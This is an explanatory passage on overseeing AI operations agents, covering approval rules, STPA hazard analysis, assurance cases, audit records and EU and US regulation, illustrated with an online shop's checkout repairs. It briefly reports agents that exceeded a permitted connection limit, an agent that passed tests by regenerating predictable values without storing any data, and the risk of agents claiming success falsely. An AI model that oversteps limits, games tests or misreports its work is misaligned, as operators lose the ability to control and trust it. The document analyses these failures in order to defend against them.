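Some engineers and companies think a person should approve every consequential change. A person may know things that telemetry doesn't record, such as a promise to a customer or a colleague's half-finished migration. The independent test of auto mode shows how often an automatic reviewer can mistake an unclear request for permission. A named approver also makes it clear who is responsible. AWS's operations agent requires approval for every change to customers' resources, and after the Kiro outage Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

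Others argue that people are too slow and inattentive, and that enforced limits protect better than human approval. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to wake up and approve a repair, 9,000 orders will be waiting. A credential that can't delete the database limits the agent even when nobody is watching. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* argues that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, because attackers can manipulate a model's judgment.

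Anthropic's tester study shows that a hurried approver can add little protection. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those 116, so requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses only to 110.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how many bad changes the reviewer would catch. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed change is harmful, $v$ the share of harmful changes the reviewer would stop, $L$ the length of the outage that a harmful change would cause, and $t$ the time approval takes. If customers are already without service, waiting for approval reduces the expected outage when

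$$p\,v\,L > t$$

Suppose one change in 50 would cause a 24-hour outage, and approval takes 15 minutes. A careful reviewer who stops 90% of harmful changes prevents about 26 minutes of outage per change on average, so the wait is worthwhile. A reviewer as inattentive as the testers prevents only about four minutes, which is less than the wait. The shop should then improve the review or take the permission away from the agent, because a chance of about one in 50 of a 24-hour outage is unacceptable with or without that reviewer.

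Enforced limits also have a weakness, because they stop only the harm that someone foresaw. A person can notice that a permitted change makes no sense, but only if approval requests are rare and informative. Limits should therefore handle routine changes, and a person should review the few that require judgment.

### A rule for the shop's three repairs

Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score that adds up a change's blast radius, its novelty and the share of its effects that tests don't cover. An agent may act alone only if the score is low enough and the change passes its other checks. But the score has no term for reversibility, and because it is a sum, low novelty can offset a large blast radius. It is safer to consider reversibility first, then blast radius, and then urgency.

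A person has to approve a change, however urgent, if the shop couldn't undo it and the loss would be unacceptable. Until a person approves it, the agent should have no credential that can make the change. If the shop could undo the change quickly and it affects only a small part of one service, the agent may act within enforced limits and report afterwards. For changes between these cases, what the agent may do depends on urgency. During an outage, it may try the change on a small part of the system while it calls an engineer. If customers are not affected, the change can wait for review.

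| Repair | Reversibility | Blast radius | Urgency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the connection pool | Quick to undo | One checkout copy at first | High, because the queue grows by 600 orders a minute | The agent raises the pool to 40 and asks for approval to go higher |
| Restart the checkout | Interrupted orders may be lost | One copy, or every customer if all four restart | High, but the relief is temporary | The agent may let one copy finish its orders and restart it; restarting all four needs approval |
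| Recreate the database | Orders since the last backup are lost | Every service that uses the database | None, because the database is healthy | The agent has no permission, and an engineer should reject the proposal |

A pool of 40 connections can serve 400 orders a second, more than six times the evening's demand, so the agent can end the slowdown without waiting for the engineer. The engineer can decide about the last ten connections in the morning.

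The rule is hardest to follow when a change is both urgent and irreversible. Suppose the database's disk will be full in ten minutes, and deleting old records would free some space. The agent should first look for a reversible way to gain time, such as adding storage or pausing the monthly reports. The engineers can also decide in advance that the agent may delete temporary files older than a week, and issue a credential that covers only those files. If neither option gains enough time and the engineer on call doesn't answer, the agent should call the next engineer and leave the records alone. The shop may have to stop taking orders for a while, but it won't lose its existing orders.

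## How is the evidence combined into a case for deployment?

Before deploying an agent, an operator may have test results, gate records, a list of permissions and a rehearsed rollback. An assurance case is an argument, built from this evidence, that the agent is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers should start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Otherwise they tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

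### Looking for unsafe actions

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT. It is used to find unsafe actions, including those a system takes when every part works as designed, whereas older methods are mostly used to find parts that could break. Site reliability engineers at Google use STPA on their own services and have developed in-house training in it.

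Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach the method in four steps:

1. The engineers list the losses they can't accept, such as lost revenue. They also list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. They ask how each action could be unsafe. The controller could omit it when the system needs it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
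4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

A USENIX article describes how Google's engineers apply this to an outage from 2021. A Google program reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice of it, and the reduction eventually caused a significant outage. The engineers had paid close attention to the program's quota algorithm but understood its usage data less well.

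It is easier to find a cause after an outage than before one, so this example is weak evidence that STPA prevents outages. Thomas and colleagues report a better test, in which 26 engineer-hours of STPA uncovered seven critical flaws in a design that Google had approved and was ready to ship. They don't say what another method would have found in the same time.

### Four ways to get the pool change wrong

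In the shop, the agent is the controller, the checkout is what it controls, and the action is restoring the connection pool. The losses to avoid are missing orders and lost sales.

| Unsafe action | In the shop | Constraint that would prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | All 5 connections are busy and orders are waiting, but the agent changes nothing | Separate software calls an engineer if the queue is still growing after five minutes |
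| Wrongly given | The database is already overloaded, and the agent enlarges the pool and sends it more work | The gate requires a measurement showing that the database has spare capacity |
| Given at the wrong time | An engineer approves 50 connections just before midnight on the last day of the month, and the agent applies the change after the accounting job has started | The gate repeats its checks immediately before the change |
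| Stopped too soon | The agent changes one of the four checkout copies and then runs out of time | The software around the agent completes or reverses a partial rollout |
| Continued too long | The agent keeps adjusting the pool after the checkout has recovered | The agent's credential expires once the health checks pass |

The midnight change would be safe on most other days, but with the accounting job running it could push the database past its limit of 200 connections.

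The engineers then look for causes. Thomas and colleagues sort these into four classes. If the agent fails to fix a pool that is too small, the classes might look like this:

- **Controller.** The agent has the right data but takes the timeouts as a sign that the database is broken.
- **Feedback.** The shop's metrics cover processor use but not connections, so the agent can't see the problem.
- **Control path.** The agent sends the change, but a deployment freeze blocks it.
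- **Controlled process.** The checkout receives the new setting but reads its pool size only at startup, so nothing changes.

A better model would help mainly with the first of these. The other three are faults in the system around the agent, and testing the model alone would miss them.

The analysis stays manageable because the agent can take only a few kinds of action. With free shell access, it could run thousands of commands, and the engineers could never be sure they had considered them all. STPA doesn't show how likely an unsafe action is, so the engineers need test results to estimate that.

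### An assurance case for the shop

Suppose the shop's engineers want to let the agent set the production checkout's pool to between 6 and 40 connections without approval. They claim that these changes will never delete a stored order and will harm customers no more than about once a year. The claim covers one version of the model with fixed instructions, tools and permissions, but not restarts or any other service.

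The engineers divide the claim into four sub-claims and record the evidence against each one as well as the evidence for it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete stored orders | Engineers tried forbidden commands with the agent's credential in a test copy, and all of them failed | The live credential has the same permissions | The PocketOS token could do much more than its owner believed |
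| No permitted pool size overloads the database | The services and the accounting job need at most 70 + 70 + 40 + 20 = 200 connections | Nothing else uses the database | The total leaves no connection free |
| The agent's changes rarely harm customers | 300 test runs without an unsafe change | The runs are independent and resemble real incidents | In Incident-Arena, some agents fixed a pool and then raised it above the permitted maximum |
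| The system notices a harmful change and reverses it | Rollback started in 18 of 20 test rollouts with a planted fault | Real faults show up in the same health measures | Rollback didn't start in the other two |

The limit of one harmful change a year comes from the test runs. If the checkout slows down twice a week, the agent makes about 100 pool changes a year. After 300 clean runs, the engineers can rule out a rate of harmful changes above about 1 in 100, or about one a year.

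The counter-evidence on connections should lead the engineers to change the limit. A total of exactly 200 connections satisfies the rule but could leave none for an engineer who needs to connect to the database during an outage. A limit of 35 would leave five connections free, and the checkout could still serve 350 orders a second.

The strongest evidence against letting the agent make this repair also comes from Incident-Arena. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked near the top overall but failed most of its trials on the task where the only fault was a badly sized connection pool. The engineers could reply that an unsuccessful repair isn't necessarily harmful and that the gate blocks any size above the limit. But an agent might report success while customers are still waiting, so the incident should stay open until a separate load check passes.

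The case for deployment should report rollback rates separately for faulty and healthy rollouts. Bilal and colleagues give a made-up example in which 20 of 40 test rollouts contain a planted fault. Rollback starts in 18 of the 20 faulty rollouts and 2 of the 20 healthy ones. The overall rollback rate of 50% isn't useful to the operator, but the separate rates show that rollback caught 90% of the faults and interrupted 10% of the healthy rollouts. With only 20 faulty rollouts, the true share of faults caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

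The argument can fail even if all four sub-claims are well supported. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test or a proof compares software with written requirements, under a model of the environment where it will run. The requirements may omit something that people want, and the model may omit something about the real system. The paper describes an agent that had to speed up a program for storing and retrieving values. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store anything. It regenerated the test's values, which were predictable. The requirements didn't state that the program had to keep the values customers gave it, and the test data were unlike real data.

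Krentsel and colleagues argue that in a changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. In the shop, the requirements might not cover customers who ordered twice during the slowdown, and the test copy might lack an old payment system. The engineers should therefore give the claim an expiry date and plan how to learn from live use.

### The assurance contract

An assurance case explains why an agent is safe enough. An operator also needs rules that software can check each time the agent runs. The assurance contract that Bilal and colleagues propose supplies such rules for each authority level *k*:

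$$C_k = (T_k,\ R_k,\ G_k,\ U_k,\ B_k)$$

Here *T* is the set of permitted tools, *R* the evidence the agent must collect, *G* the gates, *U* the rules for rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and *B* the budgets for cost, time, uncertainty and risk. Bilal and colleagues define two levels at which the agent can only read, and a third that combines proposing changes with limited execution.

| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and records | Budgets and success |
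|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search and summarise | Source of each observation, and its age where available | Removal of sensitive data, required citations, rate limits | A record of the evidence | Finds evidence faster with a limited number of tool calls |
| Analyst | Also query telemetry and diagnose | Several hypotheses, checked for contradictions | Citations to tool results, rules for stopping, no unsupervised changes | A report that includes rejected hypotheses | Ranks the true cause near the top within a time limit |
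| Limited executor | Also draft changes and apply approved kinds | The exact change, its preconditions and risk, and evidence that rollback is ready | Checks of policy and invariants | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation afterwards | Breaks no checked invariant and rolls back quickly |
| Continuous controller | Read and change continuously within narrow limits | Current readings, the reason for acting, and evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, periodic audits | Signed log of actions and scheduled reviews | Speeds up recovery without causing more faults over time |

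After a run, a program can check whether the agent kept to the contract. The agent must have collected the required evidence, stayed within its budgets, passed the gate before each change it executed, and followed the rules for rollout, rollback and records. Suppose the shop's agent restores the pool without first recording its old size. The checkout recovers, but the agent has broken the contract because nobody could have undone the change reliably. A test that checked only whether the checkout recovered would have counted this run as a success.

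The risk budget is a limit ε on the chance that a change breaks a policy or an invariant:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon$$

The operator has to estimate this chance from tests on a stated set of incidents, using an independent oracle to identify violations. The agent's reported confidence, even if it is 99%, can't be used as the estimate.

Bilal and colleagues offer the contract as a template and don't suggest that anyone has implemented or validated every part of it at every level. Their review shows that research is still far from doing so. Of the 185 records they reviewed, 28 directly evaluated a language model or an agent on operations work, and 13 of those covered operational systems. Eight of the 13 systems were read-only, and six of these eight worked with production data or real incidents. The other five could propose or make limited changes, but researchers tested four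 of them only in controlled settings. None of the 13 was a broad continuous controller with independent assurance, and no study tested the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

So there is less evidence for systems with more authority. The exact counts are less certain than this trend, because the reviewers didn't classify each record twice independently and companies may run agents they haven't publicly described. Older kinds of automation have a better track record. Balasubramanian found production deployments of predictive autoscaling and of methods for stopping failures from spreading between services.

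### Keeping the case valid

An assurance case describes the agent and the shop as they were when the engineers wrote it. The engineers need records of what the agent does so they can notice when the case stops being true.

Bilal and colleagues set out a minimum audit record:

- the version of the policy in force
- the evidence the agent retrieved and where it came from
- every tool call with its inputs and outputs
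- the changes the agent proposed and the changes it executed
- the check results that allowed each change

They also recommend logs that reveal tampering. The agent should not have permission to edit them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) adds two risks from an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools. A call to the model may go unlogged, or the record may attribute two results to different model versions without flagging it. The shop's log should therefore include the model version for every call.

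Near misses give an earlier warning than incidents. Suppose the agent makes 50 proposals a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the gate catches nine out of ten harmful ones. On average, a harmful change would reach the shop's live systems about every 200 days, but the gate would block one about every 22 days. Engineers should investigate each blocked change, each rejected request and each automatic rollback. The problem behind Google's 2021 outage existed as a near miss for several weeks before the outage. To investigate incidents, Google uses CAST, a method based on the same theory as STPA.

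An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed. If the shop promises that its checkout will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The USENIX article argues that error budgets don't suit some failures, such as data loss and privacy breaches, because the acceptable number is zero. The shop should therefore protect stored orders by restricting the agent's permissions, not by setting an error budget.

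The operator should decide in advance which events will reduce the agent's authority, because people will be tempted to explain an incident away after it happens. Bilal and colleagues recommend less autonomy when metrics, logs and traces disagree, and when existing tests don't cover the settings that a change affects. The shop's list of these events might look like this.

| Event | What happens to the agent |
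|---|---|
| A stored order disappears | It can only read until the engineers finish a review |
| Its changes cause more than ten minutes of downtime in a month | It can propose changes but not make them |
| The gate blocks three harmful proposals in a week | It can propose changes but not make them |
| Metrics and logs disagree | It needs approval for every change during that incident |
| The supplier replaces the model | It can propose changes until the new version passes the tests |

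Software can apply these reductions automatically. Only a person should restore the authority, after looking at the cause.

Because the case is divided into sub-claims, the engineers can tell what to check again after a change. If the shop changes the model or its instructions, the 300 test runs no longer count as evidence, but the permission tests and the connection total still do. If the shop adds a service that uses the database, the engineers have to recalculate the connection total and update the test copy. A new tool gives the agent new actions, so the engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis for those actions and run new tests. Software can also keep checking some assumptions, for example by recalculating the connection total every day.

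Requirements also change. Krentsel and colleagues note that a company may not realise it wants a human to approve refunds until an agent has paid its first four-figure refund. They recommend using evidence from live operation to revise the requirements, the model of the environment and the tests, and then checking the software again.

### Can the case become mere paperwork?

Critics, including Leveson, object that people write assurance cases to satisfy a manager or a regulator, and that authors who want to deploy a system will find evidence for deploying it.

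In 2009, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had already assumed it was safe and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. They failed to deal with a fire hazard, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

Language models could make the problem worse, because they can produce a long and convincing safety document in minutes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists ways an AI-assisted analysis can go wrong. For example, someone may tamper with the system description, or the tool may email a report with unresolved errors. Having more AI agents review the document is not enough, because the agents may all rely on the same incomplete requirements, as Krentsel and colleagues point out.

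The objection is a good reason to change how engineers write the case. They can begin with possible harm, as STPA does, before deciding what to claim. Someone who gains nothing from the deployment should look for counter-evidence and have the power to stop it. Before testing starts, the engineers should write down which results would make them reject the agent. Where possible, they should also link each sub-claim to a live measurement that would show if it stopped being true. If a case has never led anyone to lower a limit or delay a deployment, it is probably just a formality.

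An operator that deploys an agent without writing a case for deployment still decides how much authority to give it, but doesn't record why. At AWS and PocketOS, credentials allowed more than the task required. Writing down what each credential could do, and then testing whether that was true, might have exposed the problem.

### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. These systems include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for these components. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. By October 2026, only one of the technical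 standards meant to help companies comply had appeared.

The category is also narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system has to meet three conditions:

- Its provider intends it as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
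- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. It excludes systems that handle trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. An agent that repairs an ordinary company's website, shop or internal software would not be high-risk under this category, because the shop isn't a critical entity and a wrong pool size doesn't physically damage anything.

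Some cases are less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that a system can also count as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody intended it for safety. An agent that adjusts cooling in a critical entity's data centre to save energy is an optimisation tool, but a serious mistake could overheat the equipment. The Commission seems to require a fairly direct link to the harm. It excludes a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances, although bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability. But several of its electricity exclusions apply because the system only advises people, and that reason wouldn't cover an agent that switched electrical loads itself.

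The European Commission consulted on a draft of the guidelines in the summer of 2026 and, according to the software company Secure Privacy, planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't law, but authorities will use them as a starting point for interpreting the Act. The Commission warns that the examples in the guidelines aren't exhaustive and may change.

McCann FitzGerald adds that the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A company that often replaces its agent's model shouldn't rely on this exemption, because a new model might count as a significant change.

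Two other EU laws matter more to many operators today. NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that works through national laws, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. They have to manage risks through measures such as access control, backups and incident handling, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A 2024 regulation adds change-management duties for cloud providers and some other digital companies. If an emergency prevents one of these companies from following its normal change procedure, it has to document the result of the change and explain why it couldn't follow the procedure. This would apply to a repair made during an outage by either an agent or an engineer.

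DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. They have to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. More detailed rules require the function that approves a change to be independent of the functions that request and implement it. A bank therefore couldn't let one agent propose, approve and apply a change. The bank might argue that engineers had approved a narrow class of changes in advance, but it would have to persuade its supervisor.

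A shop that sells only its own goods isn't an online marketplace under NIS2 or a financial firm under DORA, though its payment company probably falls under DORA. The shop still has duties under data protection law, which treats the accidental destruction of customers' personal data as a breach. Those duties would apply if an agent deleted the orders database, with its names and addresses, even if the agent wasn't high-risk under the AI Act.

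### Official advice in the United States

The best-known US guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023. It describes how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. The framework fits well with an assurance case but doesn't specify a failure rate or a list of permitted actions. In February 2026 NIST started an initiative to develop standards for AI agents, including their security and identity.

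In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance with Australian and other agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. The guidance covers AI agents among other kinds of AI, and advises operators to keep people in control and ensure systems can fail safely. It doesn't bind private companies, but a customer or insurer could make it a condition of a contract.

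Bilal and colleagues rightly separate standards and official guidance from experimental evidence. A standard can define what an operator should do, but it doesn't show that doing so works. In the shop's assurance case, a statement that the agent follows NIST's framework would explain how the engineers organised their work, but they would still need the permission tests, the 300 runs and the rollback rehearsals.
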